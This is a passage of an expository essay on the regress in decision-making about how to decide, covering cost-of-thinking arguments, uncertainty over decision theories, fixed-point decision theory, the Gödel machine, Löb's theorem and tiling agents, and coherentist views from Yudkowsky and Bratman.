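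The problem arises because the calculation at each level leaves out that level's own cost. The second-level rule looks cheap only because its cost doesn't yet include what the firm must pay to tell a low wage from a high one. Hacking proposed ignoring the effort of the last level of thinking, but in Mongin's firm, ignoring that effort is what makes each rule look better than the one below.

The example is less damaging than it first appears. If all the one-case rules cost the same, the firm makes 100 units at a low wage and 60 at a high wage whichever level it stops at. Only the rule it uses to reach these numbers keeps changing. Mongin recognises that measuring convergence by the first-level decisions might give different results. He also points out that his result relies on a single wage affecting the costs at every level, and he describes the whole case as an argument, not an impossibility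 theorem.

A defender of optimisation might say that people reason only up to some finite level, so what happens above it is irrelevant. Mongin replies that if agents optimise up to level *n* and no further, they may not really be optimising. If their behaviour also happens to be optimal at the higher levels, he argues, the defender is making a claim about those levels and needs the regress to support it. Another defence is that every decision principle has the same problem. Mongin's counterexample is the routine "optimise up to some level, and above that always keep the rule from the level below". This routine settles by construction, although he grants that it may be grossly inefficient.

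Lipman and Mongin can both be right, because Lipman asks whether the list of options stops growing and Mongin asks whether the recommended rule stops changing. In Lipman's model, the firm would choose once from a single list of all its possible rules, with their costs as the firm perceives them. Mongin's argument suggests asking what that choice costs, and Lipman can answer "nothing" only because the model treats the firm's gut-level view as final.

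### Uncertainty about which theory to follow

An agent may also be unsure which decision theory is correct. It then needs a second-level rule for what to do when theories disagree, and it may be unsure about that rule too. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, compares two such rules that philosophers have discussed. One is to follow the theory the agent thinks most probable, and the other is to choose the option that is most probably permissible. Suppose the agent gives 40 per cent probability to a theory that permits only act A, and 30 per cent to each of two theories that permit only act B. The first rule recommends A and the second recommends B. An agent that is unsure which rule to follow seems to need a third-level rule, and so on.

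In some cases the levels converge. For example, an agent might face an option with an even chance of being worth 0 or 96, and consider two theories of how to value it equally likely to be right. The first theory uses the average, and the second, more cautious theory uses the midpoint between the average and the worst case. They value the option at 48 and 24. At the second level, the agent applies the same theories to its uncertainty between those two values and gets 36 and 30. At the third level, it gets 33 and 31.5. Each level cuts the disagreement by three quarters, and both values approach 32.

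The limit can contain information that no finite level does. If a second option is worth exactly 32, then at every finite level one theory ranks the first option higher and the other ranks it lower. An agent that goes up a few levels hoping for agreement will never find out that the two options are equally good, but it can do so by summing the series, which takes a few lines of algebra.

The values always converge in this way under fairly demanding conditions. The agent must measure value on a single numerical scale that all the theories share. It must take only a finite number of theories seriously, and each theory must give a verdict in every case, with verdicts that vary smoothly with the values it receives. The same theories, with the same probabilities, must apply at every level. The agent must also accept a principle of compromise, on which an option's final value lies strictly between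 the lowest and highest verdicts whenever the verdicts differ.

If the theories react abruptly or change from level to level, the disagreement may shrink at every step without disappearing. For example, the lowest and highest verdicts might approach 30 and 34, so that the gap never falls below 4. The agent can then ask what to do about an option whose value remains unsettled between 30 and 34, and theories about that form a new level above all the finite ones. If we continue the series through the ordinals, as Lipman does, the gap must eventually close, because the lowest verdict rises at every step while a gap remains, and there are more steps than numbers it can pass through. This argument still requires the principle of compromise, a common scale and complete theories, with only finitely many at each level.

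Theories that allow no compromise cause more trouble. Suppose an option has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. At every level, the agent is 99 per cent confident in taking the average and 1 per cent confident in a theory that considers only the worst case, under which the option is always worth 0. Taking the average gives 99 at the first level, 98.01 at the second, and 100 × 0.99ᵏ at level *k*. The value is about 37 by level 100, less than 1 by level 500, and 0 in the limit. The agent therefore ends up preferring a guaranteed penny to the option, because of a theory in which it has only 1 per cent confidence.

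If the agent gives even slight probability at every level to both a theory that looks only at the worst case and one that looks only at the best case, the verdicts never converge and always range from 0 to 100. They can converge if levels with only compromising theories keep recurring, even occasionally.

An agent that gets an answer has relied on the principle of compromise at every level of the regress, and it could have doubted that principle too. This gives some support to Tarsney, who argues that because of the regress, we must accept at least one norm that applies to agents whatever they believe about it. Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should act on their own beliefs about what they ought to do. Tarsney reads Lin as also accepting such a norm, but a different one, based on what Lin calls adaptive rationality.

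### Predictions that affect what they predict

Fixed points also matter to a planner because it has to predict its own behaviour, and the prediction may change the behaviour. Let X be the statement "this agent gives X a probability below one-half". If the agent gives X a probability of 0.3, X is true and its probability should be 1. If the agent gives it 0.7, X is false and its probability should be 0. Any probability the agent gives X is therefore wrong.

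We can draw this as a graph, with the agent's probability along the bottom and the probability that would then be correct up the side. A fixed point lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The graph for X runs along the top, drops suddenly to zero at one-half, and never touches the diagonal. If it had no jump, it would have to touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many probabilities at once. It says that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region of ordinary finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

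Kakutani's theorem handles some of the jumps. It covers functions that assign each point a set of values, as long as each set is non-empty and convex and the graph is closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. For X, we can fill in the jump by assigning the probability one-half every value from 0 to 1. One-half is then among its own values, so it counts as a fixed point. Both theorems guarantee that a fixed point exists, but there may be many, and neither theorem shows which one an agent will reach.

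A reflective oracle fills in the jumps by sometimes answering at random. It is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number *p* and reports whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is greater than *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. For a program that is sure to finish, the oracle must answer "yes" if the chance is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the chance is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

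Suppose a contrary program asks the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one-half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0 and the answer is wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and random answers are allowed in that case. An argument like Kakutani's shows that a single oracle can meet these requirements for all programs at once. Agents that consult it can reason about themselves and one another without contradiction, so this kind of self-prediction is coherent. But the result doesn't give an agent a way to do it, because no ordinary computer program can implement the oracle in full.

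A prediction often has too many fixed points rather than none. For example, a jumper's chance of clearing a gap might always equal her confidence that she will clear it. Any degree of confidence is then correct once she has it, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer one to another. But she wants to get across, which gives her a reason to be certain that she will.

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, applies this reasoning to every choice. The agent starts with a function *b*, which takes a set of probabilities *p* and gives the probabilities that would be correct if the agent believed *p*. The agent may adopt *p* only if *b*(*p*) = *p*, so that believing *p* doesn't make *p* wrong. Among the beliefs that pass this test, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility. If *b* is continuous and the set of possible beliefs is suitably closed and bounded, Brouwer's theorem guarantees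 that at least one belief passes.

FixDT needs no separate list of actions. If a robot's motor responds to the robot's belief that the motor will run, then "the motor will run" and "the motor will stay off" can both be self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by adopting one of them. This would stop the regress neatly, since choosing a belief and choosing an action become the same step. But the robot would first have to learn which of its beliefs are self-fulfilling.

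### Which self-fulfilling beliefs an agent can learn

Suppose that when the robot gives the motor a probability *p* of running, the motor runs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This function has three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1. The robot observes only whether the motor runs, not the function or any probability. It gives more weight to hypotheses that would have moved its belief towards what happened.

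If the robot's belief is at 0.9, the motor runs about 97 per cent of the time. This is more often than the robot expects, so the hypotheses that assign a higher probability gain weight and the belief moves towards 1. At 0.55, the motor runs about 57 per cent of the time, so the belief again rises, moving further from one-half. The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby beliefs, while the one at one-half repels them. The robot can therefore learn from experience to turn the motor fully on or off, but it won't learn to use the middle setting, even if that setting is best.

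The robot can also fail to find an attracting fixed point. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true function and to a false hypothesis on which the motor runs with probability *p*/2. The average of the two functions has only one fixed point, at 0. The robot therefore believes that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither loses weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on. It can't try out the belief that the motor will run, because its present hypotheses imply that holding this belief would make it false.

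A designer could make the best settings easier to learn by changing how the motor responds. The wiring could take the robot's probabilities, shift them towards better outcomes, and run the motor accordingly, so that only the best action would be a fixed point. But the wiring would then need a way to rank outcomes, and it would be doing part of the robot's planning.

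## The view that an agent should change itself only on proof

One cautious policy is for a self-modifying program to change its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Without such caution, it could make a mistake that it can't later correct. A robot whose false belief keeps its motor off will never observe anything that corrects the belief. A program that rewrites its own code can get stuck in the same way, and it may delete the routine that would have detected the mistake. Requiring proof looks like a good place for the regress to stop, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the program searched for it. A bad search method may miss a proof, but it can't make a harmful change provably useful. The difficulty is that much of what the program needs to prove concerns its own later proofs.

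### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out the best-known design for a program of this kind. His group's earlier self-modifying programs kept or undid changes according to how much reward followed, but a Gödel machine needs a proof in advance. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formula can refer to itself. The machine has a single life of *T* time steps, and at any moment its goal is to maximise the reward it can expect over the rest of that life:

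*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and E is an average over the ways the environment might respond. Thinking uses steps of the agent's lifetime, so the formula already accounts for the time spent thinking.

The machine works as follows.

1. It starts with an initial solver, an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, which may be quite poor.
2. Alongside the solver it runs a proof searcher, which keeps generating pairs. Each pair consists of a program that would rewrite the machine's code and a proof about the effects of running that program.
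3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. A target theorem states that the machine will get more utility by running the rewriting program at a certain time *t* than by leaving its code as it is and continuing to search.
4. If *t* is still far enough off, the routine flips a switch, waits until *t*, and hands control to the rewriting program. That program may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

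In symbols, the target theorem is

*u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(keep searching at *t*)

The theorem has to name a time because checking a proof takes a while, and what was true of the machine when the check began may be false when it ends. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side of the comparison, as long as it can prove which is larger. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than installing the change takes, even if the exact saving is unknown.

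The searcher builds proofs using only a few instructions, such as copying out an axiom or applying a rule of inference, and none of them can insert an invalid step. The search is very slow because it gives each possible proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best such program would need alone, but for this 20-instruction program the multiple is about 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, 10²⁰ steps take more than 3,000 years. The machine may find a way to speed up its searcher, but it must first prove, at the original speed, that the change is worthwhile.

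### One test for every level

Schmidhuber argues that the machine won't take the first rewrite that beats its present code if waiting would be better, because it compares switching now with continuing to search. Suppose that its present code would earn 100 if it never changed, and that the searcher has found a rewrite worth 105. If continuing to search is worth 108, because a better rewrite will probably turn up, then the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. If the search is so slow that continuing is worth only 103, the machine should switch now. Any switch it makes is therefore better than waiting for another, and Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal". It is optimal only relative to the goal, the axioms and the initial searcher, so a much better rewrite may exist that this searcher would never have found.

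On the other side of the comparison, the value of switching likewise depends on everything the new code will later do, including rewriting itself. So a proof that the switch is worthwhile already covers the rewrites that the switch makes possible, the rewrites that those lead to, and so on. Schmidhuber concludes that all the meta levels collapse into one. The machine needs no second test for changes to how it makes choices, because the same test applies to whatever part of the code a rewrite would alter.

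This resembles the view that planning is an act to judge by its results, but it requires proof instead of an estimate. It also requires more to be specified at the outset. The initial axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what resources each instruction uses, which events count as reward, how the environment may behave, and what the initial code is. They also include ordinary arithmetic, probability theory, and the utility function. The machine can change even the axioms and the utility function, but only if it can prove by the old ones that the new ones are better. For example, it can't adopt a bogus utility function that assigns enormous rewards, because the change would have to score well under the present function.

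The regress stops at the axioms that the designer wrote. Suppose they state that a certain sensor never fails. If it does fail, the machine may "prove" that a harmful rewrite is useful, and later versions will have no better axioms for detecting the mistake. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, and a false claim about a sensor usually wouldn't cause a contradiction. The guarantee therefore needs the stronger assumption that the system is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true.

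The demand for proof is less strict than it sounds, because the target theorem concerns expected reward. The agent can prove that a gamble is worth taking without proving that it will succeed. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8.00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can't work out the best route to the supermarket in time, but it can prove that leaving now is better than staying hungry and settle the details later.

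Schmidhuber also accepts that in some environments the machine could never prove any target theorem, and so would never change. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly, since people often change their methods on evidence well short of proof, and sometimes they are right to. The machine could use the same evidence if its probability axioms were rich enough, but the designer would have to supply them, and Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems a practical machine should start with.

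### Trusting a successor without predicting it

To prove that a switch is worthwhile, the agent has to prove something about what the new code will do. If the code were simple enough, the agent could trace it step by step. But an agent usually builds a better planner to find actions its present one wouldn't, and if it could predict all those actions, it could take them without the new planner.

A weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. The player can rely on general facts, such as the program's record or how it searches. An agent can likewise judge a smarter successor by its design without predicting its particular actions. Writers on agent foundations call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had trouble portraying characters more intelligent than himself.

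If the agent acts only on proof, it seems to need only one general fact to trust a similar successor, which is that the successor will do only what it has proved to be safe. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, agents with the same axioms can trust each other in this way if they can prove that the others' conclusions will be true.

A Gödel machine faces the problem even with a modest rewrite. Suppose the new code differs only in searching for proofs twice as fast. It will reach some rewrites that the old code would never have had time to consider, and the old machine has to show that making them won't do more harm than good. The natural argument is that the new machine will make them only after proving them useful, but this assumes that what the machine proves is true. The machine might find some other proof that a particular speed-up is worthwhile, but Schmidhuber's collapse of the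 levels doesn't supply one. It also makes the proof harder, because a single proof must now cover every later rewrite.

### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Write Prov(*A*) for the statement that *T* has a proof of *A*. One would expect *T* to be able to prove that if it has a proof of *A*, then *A* is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it usually can't:

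if *T* proves Prov(*A*) → *A*, then *T* proves *A*

*T* can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If *T* can't prove the conjecture, it can't prove even the weaker claim "if *T* proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true".

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *A*". Gödel's methods guarantee that *T* can express such a sentence.

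1. *T* proves that *S* is equivalent to Prov(*S*) → *A*.
2. Suppose *T* has a proof of *S*. It then has a proof of Prov(*S*) → *A*. It also has a proof of Prov(*S*), because checking a finite proof is a matter of arithmetic. Together these give a proof of *A*. *T* can follow this argument itself, so *T* proves Prov(*S*) → Prov(*A*).
3. Now assume that *T* proves Prov(*A*) → *A*. With step 2, *T* proves Prov(*S*) → *A*.
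4. By step 1 this is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
5. Since *T* proves *S*, it also proves Prov(*S*), and step 3 then gives *A*.

If *A* is the statement 0 = 1, then Prov(*A*) → *A* amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. By Löb's theorem, *T* can then prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

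### The obstacle, line by line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal *G* is that the town below stays dry. It takes an action only if *T* proves that the action leads to *G*. It is considering handing the dam over to a successor, a faster program that uses the same rule and the same *T*. Let Opens(*n*) mean "the successor opens gate *n*", and suppose for simplicity that the successor will open exactly one gate.

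1. The program may activate the successor only if *T* proves that doing so leads to *G*.
2. From the successor's code, *T* can prove that the successor opens a gate only when there is a proof that this is safe. For every *n*, Opens(*n*) → Prov(Opens(*n*) → *G*).
3. *T* can also prove that the successor will open some gate.
4. So *T* proves that there is a gate *n* for which both Opens(*n*) and Prov(Opens(*n*) → *G*) hold.
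5. To get from here to *G*, the program has to replace "*T* proves that opening gate *n* leads to *G*" with "opening gate *n* leads to *G*". It doesn't know which gate the successor will choose, so it needs this step for every gate.
6. By Löb's theorem, *T* allows the step for gate 417 only if *T* already proves that if the successor opens gate 417, the town stays dry. The same goes for every other gate.

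The program can therefore approve the successor this way only if it could have proved that each gate is safe without mentioning the successor's checks. If opening gate 417 would flood the town, the program has to prove that the successor won't open it, and it can't give the successor's rule as the reason. It has to predict the successor's behaviour some other way, which is what Vingean reflection was supposed to avoid.

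Nothing is wrong with the successor. An engineer who trusts *T* would approve it at once, because she can take the step in line 5 that *T* doesn't allow. The program uses *T* for everything it does, but it can't both state and prove in *T* that *T* is reliable.

### Successors that can prove less

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T* with an extra axiom for every sentence *A*, stating that if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the new axioms cover proofs in *T*, not proofs in *T*₁ itself. A program that reasons in *T*₁ can take the step in line 5 for a successor that reasons in *T*. Adding the same kind of axioms about *T*₁ gives *T*₂, and adding them about *T*₂ gives *T*₃.

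A program that starts with *T*₃ can hand over to one with *T*₂, then *T*₁, then *T*. The program with *T* can't approve any successor like itself. Starting at *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand handovers. We could also combine all the finite levels into one system, as Lipman combined his sets of options at the ordinal ω. The first program could then choose how many handovers to allow, but that number would have to be finite. Higher ordinals don't help either, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

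This may be acceptable for a machine that expects to rewrite itself only a few times. It is still an odd way to improve, because the strength of the program's reasoning doesn't tile, in the sense used earlier. Each successor may be faster and better informed than the last while being able to prove less.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as infinite sequences of agents. Each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he suspects nobody can avoid without changing the problem. His own version shows what is nonstandard about such a sequence, but it builds on his answer to an easier problem.

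### Acting on what is assertible

In the easier problem, a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a sentence *A*, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A* in the machine's own system. The machine learns only Prov(*A*), the statement that *A* is provable in that system. By Löb's theorem it can't in general infer *A* from this, so it has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The machine can't fully trust its own reasoning either. It might have a short proof that a proof of *A* exists but be unable to conclude *A*, because the proof of *A* is too long for anyone to write out.

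Weaver shows that the obvious repair, letting Prov(*A*) license whatever *A* licenses, is not enough. The machine might prove "either *A*, or *T* proves *A*" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each of *A*(0), *A*(1), *A*(2) and so on has a proof, but be unable to prove that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*. In both cases it seems the machine should be able to act, but under the repaired rule it can't.

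Weaver adds the term "assertible" to the system. Assert(*A*) means that the sentence *A* has a perfect rational justification. One of his axioms is *A* → Assert(*A*). He leaves out the reverse, Assert(*A*) → *A*, because accepting it would mean accepting every justification as sound at once, including justifications that depend on that same principle. For sentences about assertibility, he also drops the usual assumption that every sentence is either true or false. Without these two restrictions, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would cause a problem like the liar paradox.

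The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible:

Prov(*A*) → Assert(*A*)

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible and each rule of inference preserves assertibility, so the last line is assertible too. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the conclusion is Assert(*A*), not *A*. Weaver then adds the rule that if *A* licenses an action, so does Assert(*A*). With this rule, the machine can act on its assistant's report. It can also act on "either *A*, or *T* proves *A*", because Assert(*A*) follows from either half.

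This would be reckless if false sentences could turn out to be assertible. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or proves that one is assertible. Consistency isn't enough here either, because a consistent original system can contain the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, and the enlarged system then proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The machine therefore still depends on the original system being sound, which it hasn't proved. The rule for acting isn't a theorem either, and the designer has to decide to include it.

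### Successors that act

The problem is harder when the second agent can act for itself, because the first must then approve in advance every judgement the second might make. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent only think and have the first do the acting. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of the code off limits.

Suppose instead that both agents may act, and that each needs a proof that its action makes *G* assertible. The first can show that the second will have such a proof, but this only lets it conclude that it is assertible that *G* is assertible. That is one layer more than its rule permits, and Weaver's system has no axiom for removing a layer. If the first agent's rule required five layers and the second's four, the first could approve the second. But the third agent's rule would then require three layers, the fourth's two, and the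 series would run out just as the weaker systems did.

Weaver gets round this by leaving the number of layers unspecified. He introduces an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

and gives the first agent κ₁ layers, the second κ₂, and so on. Each agent can approve the next, and there is no last one. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because counting down from any whole number reaches zero. The axioms don't lead to a contradiction, however. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and any finite number of them hold if κ₁ is large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number that nobody has specified.

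All the agents now reason in one system, which is an improvement on the weakening series. But it is hard to say what an agent has learned about the dam when it proves that *G* is assertible κ₁ layers deep, if κ₁ isn't a number anyone could count to. Weaver also assumes, without proof, that his earlier theorems carry over to the system with the new constants. The first agent must also be able to prove that the second will take some action. Activating a third agent counts as an action, so this condition doesn't prevent endless delegation, a difficulty known as the procrastination paradox.

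A later paper, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), puts the restriction on the environment. It shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if the world is a causal graph (a network of causes and effects) with a specific structure. To trust their successors, the agents must be able to prove some convenient facts about the environment, so this approach is less useful to an agent that knows little about its surroundings.

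### A program that accepts chocolate

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, tries to fix the problem by changing what the agent has to prove. In the paper's toy example, someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors should include a program that refuses chocolate.

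A program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that can follow it in a finite chain of accepted successors. Equivalently, a program is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The plain rule is to take the chocolate and to accept a program *Y* exactly when *T* proves that *Y* is good. Anyone who trusts *T* can see that a program with this rule is good, but the program itself can't prove it.

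1. The program takes the chocolate, so it is good if every successor it accepts is good.
2. It accepts *Y* exactly when *T* proves that *Y* is good. To prove itself good, it must therefore prove, for every *Y*, that if *T* proves that *Y* is good, then *Y* is good.
3. One possible *Y* is a program that refuses chocolate. *T* would have to prove that if *T* proves the refuser good, then the refuser is good.
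4. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that the refuser is good. *T* also proves that it isn't, since its code refuses chocolate, so *T* would be inconsistent.

If *T* is consistent, then, a program with the plain rule rejects an exact copy of itself.

Payor's change is to define a new standard, which we can call "vouched for". A program is vouched for if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, *T* proves that the successor is vouched for. The new rule is to take the chocolate and accept *Y* exactly when *T* proves that *Y* is vouched for. To accept its own copy, a program with this rule has to prove that

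if *T* proves that *Y* is vouched for, then *T* proves that *Y* is vouched for

for every *Y*. Both halves are the same, so the proof is trivial, and the program accepts its copy.

The definition of "vouched for" refers to itself only inside a claim about what *T* proves, as does the sentence *S* in Löb's proof. One reader objected that many standards might fit such a definition, so that two programs with different versions would distrust each other. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem implies that all the versions are provably equivalent.

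The new program accepts more than copies of itself. It accepts the plain program and every successor that the plain program accepts. The drawback is that acceptance means less. When the program accepts a successor, it has established only that *T* proves that *T* proves, and so on, that later successors will take the chocolate, with one more layer for each step along the chain. Removing the layers requires assuming that *T* is sound, as Payor does to show that a program that is vouched for is also good. The people who run the program can make that assumption, but the program can't prove it.

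For the dam, this would mean that the first program hands over control once it has proved that its successor would have a safety proof for any gate it opened. Line 2 of the derivation already proves this. The program would no longer need to derive *G* itself, so line 5 would be unnecessary. An engineer who trusted *T* would lose nothing, but the program would be using a more lenient standard than the one it started with.

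The new rule still rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a candidate accepts *Y* when *T* proves that *T* proves that *Y* is vouched for. Anyone who trusts *T* would consider this just as safe. But to approve the candidate, *T* would have to prove that whenever it proves that a proof exists, the proof does exist. Löb's theorem, applied to a program that refuses chocolate, shows that no sound *T* can prove this.

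Payor tentatively attributes the problem to the length of proofs. The plain program looks for one proof of fixed length showing that all future proofs, however long, can be trusted. The new program proves only that a proof of some length will be available each time a successor comes along. Payor notes that part of this explanation still needs a citation, and credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. Another reader asked whether a small enough chance of failure in each generation would do. Payor would rather repair the logic first, though *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that reason with probabilities.

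Payor describes the result as brittle. The trick works because there was a convenient place for an extra "*T* proves that", just before another search for a proof. A successor that chose its actions in some other way might have no such place. Payor had to design the change by hand for this problem, but thinks a general theory of when a system may trust its own proofs should produce it automatically. Nobody has yet derived it from such a theory. Payor also hopes that proving "there will be a proof when I need one" is a broad principle, but acknowledges that it may work here only because the successor searches for proofs in the same way as the program that accepts it.

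## The view that goals, methods and judgements are adjusted to one another

A program that changes itself only after proving that it should still relies on a formal system whose soundness it can't prove. A coherentist would reply that one part of an agent can rely on another without a guarantee that it's sound. The agent examines each part of its thinking using the rest, treats no level as the final authority, and keeps revising until nothing it knows gives it a reason to change anything.

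The distributor who orders loaves might go through several such revisions. He finds from his records that his guesses about rain are poor, so he switches to a published forecast. Using the forecast, he calculates that he should usually order 900 loaves, but he dislikes throwing so much bread away and realises that he cares about waste as well as money. Including waste makes the calculation too long to be worth doing on an ordinary day, so he goes back to a standing order. He has changed his method because of his results, his goal because of a judgement about a particular case, and his method again because of the new goal.

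### Using a method to examine itself

*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends this kind of answer for reasoning in general. Yudkowsky believes that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of days. This is a good reason only if the future resembles the past. He could appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, but he trusts the razor because it has worked before.

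Using the evidence better doesn't remove the problem, because evidence supports a conclusion only together with some starting belief. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she began by thinking every proportion of red balls equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. If she instead knew that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11.

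Yudkowsky proposes treating "should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well his brain works in practice, and on which problems. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a specific reason for doubt. But selection would also have removed brains that learned from experience backwards, so he has some reason to expect his to work. He declares no belief beyond question. He uses his present methods throughout because he has no others, and even if he let a computer program decide instead, he would have used his own judgement in choosing to trust it.

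This is circular, but some circular reasoning is better than others. A reader of the essay distinguished between using induction to support the claim that induction works and citing the claim as support for itself, and only the first is a test. A planner that checks its old forecasts might find that events it called 70 per cent likely happened 40 per cent of the time, and it would then have to change something. It wouldn't find that error if it simply trusted its forecasts because it forecast that they were trustworthy.

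Yudkowsky's answer seems right about what an agent should do, since an agent can only think with the beliefs and methods it already has. But it doesn't show that these are enough for every agent to correct itself. Another reader suggested doubting a few beliefs at a time while relying on the rest, but admitted that a mistake in the beliefs relied on could preserve a mistake in the ones being doubted.

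### Whether a planner would keep its own norms

The philosopher Michael Bratman asks a similar question about planning. People make partial plans and fill them in later. Someone who decides in January to attend a wedding in June still has to work out how to get there, and she now has a reason to turn down other invitations for that day. Bratman thinks such plans are useful because three norms guide them, which Stanford News (2018) lists as consistency, coherence and stability. Consistency requires a person's plans to be compatible with one another. Coherence requires her to settle on the means to her ends, such as booking a dentist if she intends to have a cavity filled. Stability requires her not to reopen her plans without a reason.

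In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks whether a planning agent would keep these norms after reflecting on them. His earlier defence, quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, was pragmatic and had two tiers. People follow the norms in particular cases, and following them in general promotes much of what people care about, especially given their limited time and knowledge.

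But a reflective agent can ask why it should follow a norm on an occasion when breaking it would do no harm. The wedding guest might have a free afternoon and enjoy reconsidering her travel plans. Stable plans are useful in general, but that gives her little reason not to reconsider hers that afternoon. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested that a concern for coherence as such is a concern for "psychic tidiness".

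Bratman now adds that the norms track the conditions under which a planning agent governs itself, both at a given moment and over time. An agent that intends to spend the same day in Paris and in Rome isn't really directing what it does, even if the confusion is harmless. According to the description of his essays in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the aim of governing oneself over time is "rationally self-sustaining". An agent with this aim that reflected on its planning would find the norms worth keeping, and would keep the aim too. Bratman calls the result a modest conservatism about plans.

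Bratman's argument applies to agents that already plan and want to govern themselves over time. He accepts that an agent could act intentionally without that aim, and his argument may give such an agent no reason to acquire it. The pragmatic tier could also be weaker for a self-modifying agent. A person benefits from leaving plans alone partly because rethinking them is slow, so a machine that could rethink all its plans in a millisecond would benefit less. Its reasons for keeping a norm of stability would then depend more on self-governance, or on others' need to predict what it will do.

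### Three ways of revising

Yudkowsky and Bratman both describe an agent whose methods survive its own scrutiny. Whether an agent that starts with other methods would end up with methods like these depends on how it revises them. Let *x* be the share of its time that an agent spends planning, and suppose that it replaces *x* with a new value at each review. The table shows how *x* changes under three revision rules, starting from 0.9.

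| New value | Resting points | Values after one, two, three and four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*x* + 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.65, 0.53, 0.46, 0.43 |
| *x*² | 0 and 1 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 |
| 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 |

Under the rule 0.5*x* + 0.2, the agent approaches 0.4 from any starting value, because each review halves the remaining distance. It never reaches 0.4 exactly unless it starts there, so in practice it has to stop when the remaining changes are too small to matter.

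Under *x*², an agent that always plans (1) or never plans (0) will stay that way. Any other agent drifts towards 0, even if it starts at 0.99. The agent at 1 endorses its practice as firmly as the agent at 0 does, but a single wasted minute would take it below 1 and start it drifting towards 0.

Suppose an agent that spends a share *x* of its time on planning always decides that it should spend 1 − *x* instead. If it starts at 90 per cent, it moves to 10 per cent, then back to 90, and so on. It would stay at 50 per cent if it started there, but it never reaches that value from 90. A more cautious version of the rule, in which the agent moves only halfway towards each new value, solves the problem by taking it to 50 per cent in one step.

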